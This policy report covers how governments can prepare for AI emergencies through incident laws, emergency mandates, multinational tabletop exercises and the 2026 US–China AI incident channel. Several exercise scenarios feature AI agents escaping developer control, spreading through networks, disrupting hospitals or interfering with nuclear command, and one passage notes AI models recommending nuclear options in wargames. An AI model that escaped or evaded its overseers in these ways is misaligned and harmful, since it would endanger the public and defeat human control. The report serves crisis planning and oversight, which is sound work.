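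China has fitted AI into an emergency system built for other disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI providers, with ten incident categories and four severity levels.

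Chinese regulators had a small test in early 2026, when companies and local governments quickly adopted an AI agent called OpenClaw. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security, and the national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete important data. The response was quick, but the restrictions applied to organisations the state already controls. *Frontier Safety Policies* concludes that China's preparation for catastrophic AI risks is still underdeveloped, because most existing rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

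The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, and much of its preparation consists of state reporting requirements. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's 72-hour limit applies from January 2027. A report informs officials but does not itself give them the power to stop a model. The reports also go to state governments, while the incident channel with China belongs to the federal government, so a California official needs a standing instruction to forward serious reports to Washington.

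Domestic reporting deadlines have to be shorter than international ones. If the United States promised to notify China within 24 hours of an incident, a company in New York could obey state law and still report two days too late. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI has the same problem, because it gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Drafters can avoid this problem by starting the international clock when the government learns of the incident, but the warning will then arrive later.

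Governments can also find out in advance what others plan to do. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans for specified scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation will do and which resources it has set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two agencies that each expect the other to call the cloud provider. Organisations could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Companies may resist because a published trigger reduces their freedom to decide later, so Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the plans.

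A domestic mandate can be short. The time limits here are starting points that a legislature would need to adjust.

| Question | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | One named official, with a deputy on call |
| What starts the mandate? | An observable event, such as an AI agent operating outside its company's control |
| What happens automatically? | The company saves its records and sends a short report, and the official alerts foreign contacts |
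| What needs a decision? | Pausing a model or cutting off its computing power, for up to 72 hours |
| Who can extend a pause? | A court, after hearing the company |
| Who checks the decision afterwards? | A parliamentary committee, which receives the reasons within 30 days |

The time limit protects companies and the public from an official who treats every AI problem as an emergency. It also forces the government to gather evidence quickly, which may be difficult if the company controls most of the data. Pausing a model that hospitals or power companies use could itself cause harm, so the official needs a current list of services that depend on the model.

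A mandate of this kind can be public, unlike a negotiating position. Governments should send it to their counterparts abroad, because an official who receives an urgent call needs to know whether the caller can stop the model or can only ask the company to stop it.

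## Rehearsing AI emergencies with officials from several countries

Officials may discover faults in a draft agreement or an emergency mandate only when they try to use it. For example, a notice form may require facts that only the company has, or two ministries may each expect the other to call their foreign counterparts. A tabletop exercise, in which officials play decision-makers in an invented crisis, can expose such faults in a few hours. RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of AI simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Far fewer have brought several governments together, and research from other fields offers only limited evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency.

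### What different exercises can reveal

| Type | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, or tabletop | Officials talk through an unfolding scenario, usually for two to four hours | Unclear roles, missing powers, words that mean different things in different capitals | Whether people would act as they say, and whether equipment works |
| Wargame | Opposing teams choose moves, and rules or umpires decide the results | How rivals might react to each other, including by bluffing | What real governments would do, since the results depend on the rules |
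| Live technical drill | Engineers carry out a real task, such as cutting off a test model's computing power | How long the task takes and what breaks | Whether a minister would give the order |
| Contact test | One office calls another without warning | Whether anyone answers and understands the message | Whether that person can get a decision |

Planners should choose the type of exercise based on what they are unsure about. A ministry that doesn't know whether it can stop a model needs a live drill, because in a discussion someone will simply say that the company has switched it off. The seismic experts' worldwide trials were drills of this kind. A wargame is better for finding out how a rival would exploit a clause. One team can try to hide an incident while obeying the wording of a draft, and the drafters can see where the wording fails to prevent it.

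Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University promoted this use of wargames at a UN technology meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to their session abstract, *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (ITU, 2026), ordinary tabletop exercises rehearse who responds and how fast, while their method tests whether a treaty clause still works when adversaries exploit it and coalitions split. They were advertising their own product and the abstract gives no results, but the distinction is useful because officials can respond quickly and well even when the treaty text does not work.

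### The FlowGPT exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, have run the most relevant recent exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The organisers drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the underlying risks, so ongoing work contributed to crisis preparation.

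In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but none over people running copies of the new model.

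Seven questions took up most of the discussion:

| Question | What made it hard |
|---|---|
| When do AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis? | They could also be a routine problem that had grown faster than usual |
| How should the government treat the developer? | Acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state had promoted |
| How can officials manage a risk that nobody can measure reliably? | They depended on the developer's own assessments, which might be biased |
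| How can they prevent misuse of the open-weight model? | Monitoring it and adding safeguards are both harder |
| How should they protect critical infrastructure? | Proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on key systems |
| Can the crisis bring lasting reform? | It brought attention, money and political will, which officials wanted to spend on preparedness |
| Who should receive threat intelligence? | A small trusted group is safer, but potential adversaries may also need the warning |

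The officials wanted to agree escalation thresholds in advance, because without thresholds they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no baseline review of how exposed national systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also wanted to be able to test models themselves and to receive regular information from developers, and thought that public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to get that information. They thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

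One conclusion from the three national sessions was that governments needed international arrangements they could activate quickly, because negotiations were too slow during the simulated crisis. This supports preparing texts in advance, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Each group played a single country's cabinet, so German officials did not bargain with French ones. The finding therefore reflects what officials expect of negotiations more than how long real counterparts would take. The sessions also shared a scenario and designers, so they are not three independent tests.

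Some of the priorities follow from the scenario's design. The organisers gave the players no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT, and the players then asked for one. The officials' argument over thresholds is better evidence because it was something they did, not just something they recommended. It also fits with a British study that combined 25 expert interviews with a simulated AI security incident. The researchers called for severity thresholds for government to judge when AI-generated falsehoods require escalation, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).

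### What American exercises add

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use the same basic method, but the players advise the US president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through networks worldwide.

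The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They could hardly confront China and seek its help at the same time, so a government that guesses wrong in the first days could alienate the partner it needs most. This is a good reason to rehearse the period before anyone knows the cause. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and hardening military communications.

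All four groups thought it would help to have a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up beforehand so that both sides already understood the threat. They also wanted plans for international cooperation prepared in advance, because the scenario left too little time to arrange it. One group added that such an AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. An incident channel that relies on the public internet could therefore fail in the crisis it is meant for, so it needs a backup independent of the public internet.

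Senior decision-makers took part, but current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places. Analysts filled the other 33, and one group of 12 had a single official. The points on which the groups agreed are a useful list of problems to investigate, but they do not show that a real cabinet would come to the same view.

The scenario also affects what players ask for. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 participants in the report's ten exercises gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. The Robot Insurgency players, facing a cyberattack, wanted ways to shut down machines. If a ministry used either list alone to set its budget, its spending would mostly reflect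 which scenario the designers chose.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did more to turn its exercises into a written plan. Its first exercise on AI, in June 2024, brought more than 50 experts from companies, the US government and international government offices to Microsoft's premises in Virginia for four hours. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that the government learned whom to contact at each company, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. The exercises therefore contributed to a plan, but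 this doesn't show that companies follow it under pressure.

In the competitive game Intelligence Rising, players act as states and AI developers that are all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games between 2020 and 2024, in which cooperation was hard to achieve and deception was common. These conclusions come from the reflections of three facilitators, and giving every player the goal of building the same technology encourages rivalry, so the results cannot be used to estimate how likely real states are to cheat. They still give treaty drafters a reason to ask someone to play a cheating party before rivals sign an agreement.

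### Whether exercises improve real responses

Health agencies have rehearsed emergencies for much longer than AI agencies have. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found that exercises generally improved participants' knowledge of plans and procedures and exposed gaps, but that few studies followed participants into a real emergency. Some of the same researchers later asked health staff about their response to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Staff who had taken part in exercises tended to think they had been better prepared. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire on the day of an exercise, because the staff had been through a real emergency, but it still relies on their own accounts.

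Participants' opinions are weak evidence, partly because people who accept an invitation are often already interested in the subject. RAND invited some policymakers because they had shown an interest in AI. Participants also judge the plan before events have tested it, and an enjoyable day may make them more confident without making them better at the job, which is dangerous if the plan is bad. The written record also involves interpretation, since RAND's note-takers recorded both the capabilities that players asked for and those that the discussion seemed to imply.

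Britain's Exercise Cygnus shows that a government can find weaknesses through an exercise and still fail to fix them. In October 2016, about 950 people spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and it warned that social care might not cope. The UK's COVID-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed work on only eight of the report's 22 lessons by the time COVID-19 arrived. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning.

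One result of Cygnus matters for treaty drafters. Officials afterwards drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act. The Act became law in March 2020, within a week of its introduction in Parliament. The draft saved time even though it was written for a different disease. Care homes could not benefit in the same way, because they needed extra staff and protective equipment, which cannot be prepared on paper.

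The US health department had much less time after its own exercise. Crimson Contagion ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and the exercise exposed shortages of money and medical supplies. A draft report circulated in October, and COVID-19 reached the United States three months later. That was enough time to settle who was in charge, but not to rebuild a supply chain.

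The two cases show that finding a fault and repairing it are separate jobs, and that the repair needs its own money. A planner should therefore judge an exercise mainly by what changed in the following year. If nothing changed, a second exercise will probably find the same faults. The cases do not prove that exercises are useless, since nobody knows how the same governments would have responded without them.

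Planners could also test prepared texts more rigorously. Suppose six similar groups play the same scenario, and organisers give a draft agreement to three of them, chosen at random. If only those three reach a deal, the draft probably helped. There are 20 ways to choose three groups from six, so if the draft made no difference, the chance that the three successful groups were the three that received it would be one in 20. With eight groups split evenly, the chance would be one in 70. Smith and colleagues plan something close to this, rerunning their scenario with better tools for tracing an attack and with ready-made playbooks for players to criticise. Success would show that a draft helps officials in a game, which is not yet known, but it would not show that a draft helps in a real crisis.

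### Planning a multinational tabletop exercise

Organisers should start with an aim that the exercise can fail to meet, such as finding out whether three governments can send and understand an incident notice within six hours, using the draft form. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is a poor aim because any meeting will seem to achieve it. The aim should also name the official who will use the answer, since there is little reason to take up a minister's time if nobody needs it.

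Organisers then assign roles. Each delegation needs a decision-maker, a diplomat, a technical expert, a lawyer and a press officer. RAND asks players to represent the interests of a post without imitating the person who holds it, which makes it easier to try unfamiliar choices. Company staff should attend if possible, because a civil servant playing a company tends to be more cooperative than a real company advised by its lawyers. Organisers should also invite deputies, who may be on duty in a real emergency.

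It can help to put technical experts and decision-makers in separate groups. The UN's computing centre did this in Geneva on 6 May 2026, in an exercise for staff from UN bodies and other international organisations. The technical and leadership groups each had to propose measures and defend them under pressure (UNICC, 2026). In a multinational exercise, the same split shows whether a technical warning gets through intact to a minister and then to a foreign government.

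The scenario should be set in the near future. RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and keeps politics and known vulnerabilities much as they are today, so that players argue about the crisis rather than the forecast. Engineers should check whether each step is possible. Organisers can borrow some details from real events such as the Hugging Face breach, but copying one too closely lets players repeat what they remember from the news.

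Organisers should release information at set times. Each new piece, called an "inject", should force a decision. Delegations should receive different information, as they would in reality, and some of it should be false. A forged report is a realistic inject because AI-generated false intelligence nearly set off a US–China war in spring 2026, according to War on the Rocks. Organisers also need spare injects in case the players solve the problem early.

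A quick trial run will catch the worst mistakes. In HAIWIRE, a free exercise on AI incidents, players draw a random incident and respond to a series of random developments, which takes a small group 20 minutes or more. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) had an AI model play it in under a minute, so organisers could use AI players to find contradictions in a script. They should not use them to predict what foreign officials will do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 214 people in 48 teams with simulated players in a US–China crisis and found significant differences between the people and the simulations. Some AI models also recommend nuclear options more readily in such games.

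During play, one note-taker in each room should record times, decisions and missing facts. Afterwards, players should write down their main lessons alone before discussing them, because junior officials rarely contradict a minister who has just spoken. A rule against attributing remarks makes it easier to admit confusion. The record should separate what players did from what they said would help.

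Before anyone leaves, organisers should make a short list of the most serious faults, with a named owner and a deadline for each. The owner should be a person rather than a ministry, so that organisers know whom to ask if the fault is still there in six months. Faults that cross a border need an owner in each country and one person to coordinate their work.

### A half-day design for an incident in three countries

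The following exercise fits into four hours. It uses invented countries so that players can discuss failures without describing their own. An agent belonging to an AI company in Country A has escaped from a test. It is running in a data centre in Country B and disrupting hospitals in Country C. There are three delegations of five people each, two players for the AI company, one for the data centre's operator, three note-takers and four organisers.

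Each delegation also gets a private card. A's delegation knows that the company saved only some of its records. B's knows that the data centre also does work for B's armed forces, so inspectors would be unwelcome. C's has an intelligence report that blames A's spies, but does not know it is forged.

| Clock | Time in the story | New information | What the delegations must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | — | Rules, roles and private cards | Read and ask questions |
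| 09:15 | Day 1, 06:00 | Hospitals in C lose access to patient records; the traffic comes from B | Decide whether this is a crisis and whom to call |
| 09:45 | Day 1, 11:00 | The company tells A that an agent is missing, but is not sure it caused the disruption | A decides whether to warn the others; B and C decide what to ask |
| 10:15 | Day 1, 18:00 | A fake video shows A's minister admitting to an attack; cutting off the agent would also stop a payment service in B | Hold one ten-minute call, then decide who pauses what |
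| 10:50 | — | Break | — |
| 11:05 | Day 3, 20:00 | A copy of the agent appears in a fourth country; leaders meet that night | Negotiate, using a two-page draft |
| 12:05 | Day 3, 21:00 | The leaders need an answer | Accept, amend or refuse each part |
| 12:15 | — | None | Write down lessons individually |
| 12:25 | — | Organisers reveal the private cards | Compare what each delegation believed, then agree repairs |
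| 13:00 | — | End | — |

The draft should contain the four modules suggested earlier, on notices, joint investigation, help for the affected country and a temporary pause. Organisers can then see which modules participants still accept after an hour of bargaining. B may accept notices at once but refuse joint investigation because of its military work. The drafters would then know to prepare a version in which B's own engineers collect the evidence and outsiders only check it.

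Organisers should record how long A took to warn C after the company's call, whether all three delegations could give the same account of the incident at 10:50, and whether anyone found a legal power to pause the agent or just assumed there was one. If C acted on the forged report, they should also record how long it took someone to question it. These results can be compared with those from a later run, unlike participants' ratings of how useful they found the morning.

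The follow-up might look like this:

| Fault | Owner | Due | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| C could not tell from the form whether the agent was still running | The named incident officer in A, with counterparts in B and C | 30 days | A new form that duty staff in all three countries complete correctly |
| B's lawyer could not find a power to cut off the agent | B's chief legal adviser on technology | 90 days | A written legal opinion and, if necessary, a draft bill |
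| Nobody checked the forged report for two hours of story time | C's intelligence liaison officer | 60 days | A rule for checking a report before officials act on it |

After an exercise set in invented countries, each real delegation should check whether its own government could legally have made the same decisions, because the laws in the exercise are invented too. Delegations can keep their answers private, though countries that trust each other may want to exchange them.

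Four hours is enough to test a form and a short draft, but not a full treaty. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day event that the Canadian think tank hosted with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. A full day lets players explore several futures, but it is harder to get ministers to attend for that long. Organisers may do better to bring in senior people for the last two hours, after their staff have worked through the details.

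### When the other players are rivals

The clearest public account of an AI exercise with both American and Chinese participants comes from an unofficial dialogue. A former senior US official described the exercise anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The players represented two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". A weapon from one country hit an aircraft and killed the other's pilot. The first country then had to show that it had not intended the attack and that an algorithm was at fault.

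The players soon realised that nobody would believe this unless the government making the claim had already done a lot of work on safety standards and openness. The official thought this was a revelation to the Chinese participants, who had come to discuss broad principles. The participants went on to work on detailed testing guidelines, including standards for investigating an accident and for keeping a weapon out of use until its makers have fixed it. This practical work is better evidence than praise for the exercise. But the account comes from one American, who had reason to present the dialogue as a success. A Chinese participant might say that they had wanted the details all along.

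An exercise like this can build confidence even if it never produces a plan. Shoker and colleagues included tabletop exercises in their list of confidence-building measures for that reason. Each side learns what the other considers an accident and which words do not translate well. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general in the same dialogue, recalled that what Americans called a "system" the Chinese might call a "platform", and that the two sides understood their differences over autonomous weapons only after writing definitions down. A misunderstanding like that would do much more harm in a first call about a real incident.

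Confidence can also fall. When participants in the dialogue discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level and, perhaps joking, said the result would be one dead American. A facilitator cannot prevent every such remark. Participants are more likely to recover from one if they have met before, so rivals should hold their first exercise with people who already know each other.

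Both sides should assume that the other is collecting intelligence. The American official said so openly and did not mind, because Chinese intelligence would carry the message to Beijing faster. But players can also give away information worth protecting, such as which agency really makes decisions, how quickly their government acts, how much damage it would tolerate before retaliating, and which systems it cannot defend. They can also mislead on purpose, for instance by acting tougher than their government would, so nobody should treat a rival's moves in an exercise as a forecast.

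Organisers can limit the exposure by using invented countries, a scenario both sides have approved, and no real data about networks or weapons. They can also mix the teams, so that Americans and Chinese sit in the same imaginary cabinet. Mixing makes it harder to read a move as national policy and requires the members to solve a problem together, but it reveals less about how either government would behave. It therefore suits an early session, while separate teams are better once the aim is to test a real channel.

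The subject of a joint exercise matters as much as the seating. In July 2026, US lawmakers practised responding to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a game hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) introduces RAND's Breakwater, a game about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down. Governments have good reasons to study such questions at home, but a rival could easily see a game about attacking its data centres as planning. A joint exercise should begin with an accident that neither side wants, such as an escaped commercial AI agent disrupting hospitals in a third country.

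Later rehearsals can use harder scenarios, such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. American and Chinese members of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have warned that such interference could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A rehearsal could test both proposals before either government adopts them. Former officials could play the duty officers at each end of the hotline, with a few minutes for each message and a translation delay.

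A single exercise loses value as the officials who took part change jobs, so rival countries need a forum where they can repeat it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when the meetings are regular and narrow in scope, and both governments see some value in them. One of their models is the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea. But China cancelled those consultations, along with other talks, in August 2022, and they did not resume until 2024, so a regular schedule offers limited protection against cancellation.

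Unofficial dialogues may be a safer place to run the exercise. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* notes that Chinese and American experts have quietly kept discussing loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and terminology despite growing tensions. These experts could run the scenario each year and give both governments the same script and notes. When relations allow, the officials who staff the real incident channel could play the scenario themselves, using the actual form and line.

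## What happened when openings came in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Officials had discussed the idea on and off for almost three years, but did not agree to it until about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Supporters of steady confidence-building and supporters of crisis preparation can both cite the agreement as evidence for their approach. The order of events and the details that the two governments left out help to test those claims.

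### From Woodside to a dropped dialogue

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister had seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI. They authorised talks for 2024.

Those talks, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Chinese delegates may remember the meeting differently, since the chip controls, unlike runaway AI, were already hurting their companies.

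In Peru that November, the two sides still reached their understanding on keeping AI out of nuclear command. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. The new team showed little interest, and the talks lapsed.

A year of ongoing work had produced one narrow understanding and no arrangement that could survive an election. The AI talks continued only as long as both administrations wanted them, whereas the Cold War's seismic experts kept meeting through worse tensions, partly because they reported to a multilateral conference.

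### The agreement of September 2026

US officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. But Aalok Mehta, of the Washington think tank CSIS, said that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured talks but doubted they would happen if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

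The alarm over Mythos had restarted the conversation, but the May summit brought no announced agreement on a channel. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists new boards for trade and investment, aircraft orders and farm sales among the results, but nothing on AI.

After the summer's breaches, US and Chinese officials took up AI again alongside their trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, led this session too. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. By 21 September, Bessent was describing an emergency hotline and a shared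 effort to understand dangers such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the State Council published the same wording on AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

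The two lists match closely. Both include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, and claims that both leaders agreed to use it, but China's ministry kept "AI". The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese promised it "in November 2026". China's ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

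Neither government published anything more detailed about the channel. The Chernobyl treaties took 153 days, and one of them specified what a warning must contain and required a permanent contact point. Washington and Beijing took 71 days from Hugging Face's disclosure to agree on a promise that included neither. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl was a far worse disaster and the treaties' negotiators already had guidelines to work from.

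### What followed in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him at length. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) pointed out that he gave no start date for the alert channel and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he had not said whether the channel was operational.

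Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had moved to tighten China's access to AI technology. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Because only Washington has described the understanding in detail, either government could easily reinterpret it.

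The promised dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives 27 November as the date both governments had confirmed. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither report shows that the dialogue took place, and nothing Bessent said shows that an official in either capital could send a warning through the channel, so planners should treat both as unconfirmed.

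A slow start for the AI channel would be normal. Trump and Xi chartered their Board of Trade in May, and the White House announced in September that they had "operationalized" it. The board held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That was about six months after the charter. At the same pace, the AI channel would start work in late March 2027. A planner estimating lead times should count to the first meeting or message, because the announcement can come months earlier.

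### What the two governments did not define

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out straight away that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu suggested that an "incident" could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each would involve different ministries. The table compares what the governments have made public with what a duty officer would need.

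| Question | Public information by late November | What a duty officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones involving each country's models | A test they can apply within an hour |
| Do deliberate attacks count? | Unclear | A yes or no, with examples |
| Who answers? | The Treasury secretary and a vice-premier lead the dialogue | A named office in each country, staffed at night |
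| How fast must a warning go out? | Promptly | A limit in hours |
| What must it contain? | Nothing specified | A short form in both languages |
| What if one side stays silent? | Nothing specified | An agreed next step, such as a call between ministers |

Whether anyone uses the channel would depend on what triggers a report. The best-documented AI accidents of 2026 hit American and Australian systems, not Chinese ones. If each government had to report only accidents that harmed the other, the channel might have gone unused all year. A wider trigger, covering any AI agent that operates outside its company's control, would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face incident. American officials may dislike reporting such failures to a rival, but both sides would get practice handling cases in which neither had attacked the other.

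Deliberate attacks are harder to fit into the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that they differ from research accidents, and she wanted both leaders to learn quickly of any incident that affected nuclear command. A government will not report its own spying. If one government suspects the other of an attack, it could still use the channel to ask questions, and the other could use it to deny involvement, but officials would need different rules for that than for reporting an accident.

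The negotiators may have left these gaps because they ran out of time. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short, so the two countries would take up specific problems in November. If so, a one-page draft might have filled several of the gaps in September by naming an office in each country, setting a 24-hour limit and attaching a short form modelled on the seismic experts' Level I data.

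Officials may also have disagreed rather than run out of time. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and some of his colleagues may have preferred a vague text. The negotiating drafts would show whether officials failed to reach these questions or discussed them and could not agree.

### What experts want settled first

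玉渊谭天 argues that the two sides must first agree on what a major risk is and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The broadcaster itself had set a similar condition before the September talks. It wanted Washington to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and to show through public rules and outside audits that American companies would be bound too. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) replies that American authorities are already doing much of this. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. But these are state measures, and a federal negotiator cannot promise that the states will keep them.

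Others would begin with domestic rules. The United States still has no federal law requiring the company reports that Triolo set as a condition. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin essay, thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has a smaller aim, which he called the "low-hanging fruit". He wants each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

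While legislators work on reporting rules, the two governments could exchange notices about the incidents they already learn about from the news, company disclosures and their own security services. These notices would also give them real cases to use in arguing about a definition. The main drawback is that each side would suspect the other of reporting only what was already public.

### Whether anyone used prepared work

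Shortly before the September talks began, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published five proposals for them. The proposals are a convenient test of how much of a ready-made list negotiators adopt.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in principle, without details |
| A definition of a genuine security threat | Not in either government's list |
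| A working group on pacing AI development, with a date | A dialogue with a date, but on risks and benefits in general |
| A joint declaration that safety research should be public | Not in either list; Bessent later expected an exchange of testing methods |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Two separate lists, neither of which mentions it |

The governments accepted one proposal and part of another, both of which were familiar and required little of them. The think tank can claim little credit for either, because officials had been discussing an emergency channel since 2023 and had revived the idea by May.

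Proposals to slow AI development did much worse. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the letter did not specify how pacing would work, and on 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying China would not join one. Less than three weeks later his government agreed to the incident channel, so a small agreement was possible that month even though limits on development were not.

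Draft treaties with detailed limits had been public for at least a year, so a lack of text was not the main obstacle. No government backed those drafts. The United States had its own text for the G20, the Carolina Principles, which it introduced at a ministerial meeting at the start of September. The principles would reserve new regulation for novel problems. Governments that oppose new rules can also prepare for an opening, and hosting the meeting gives them an advantage.

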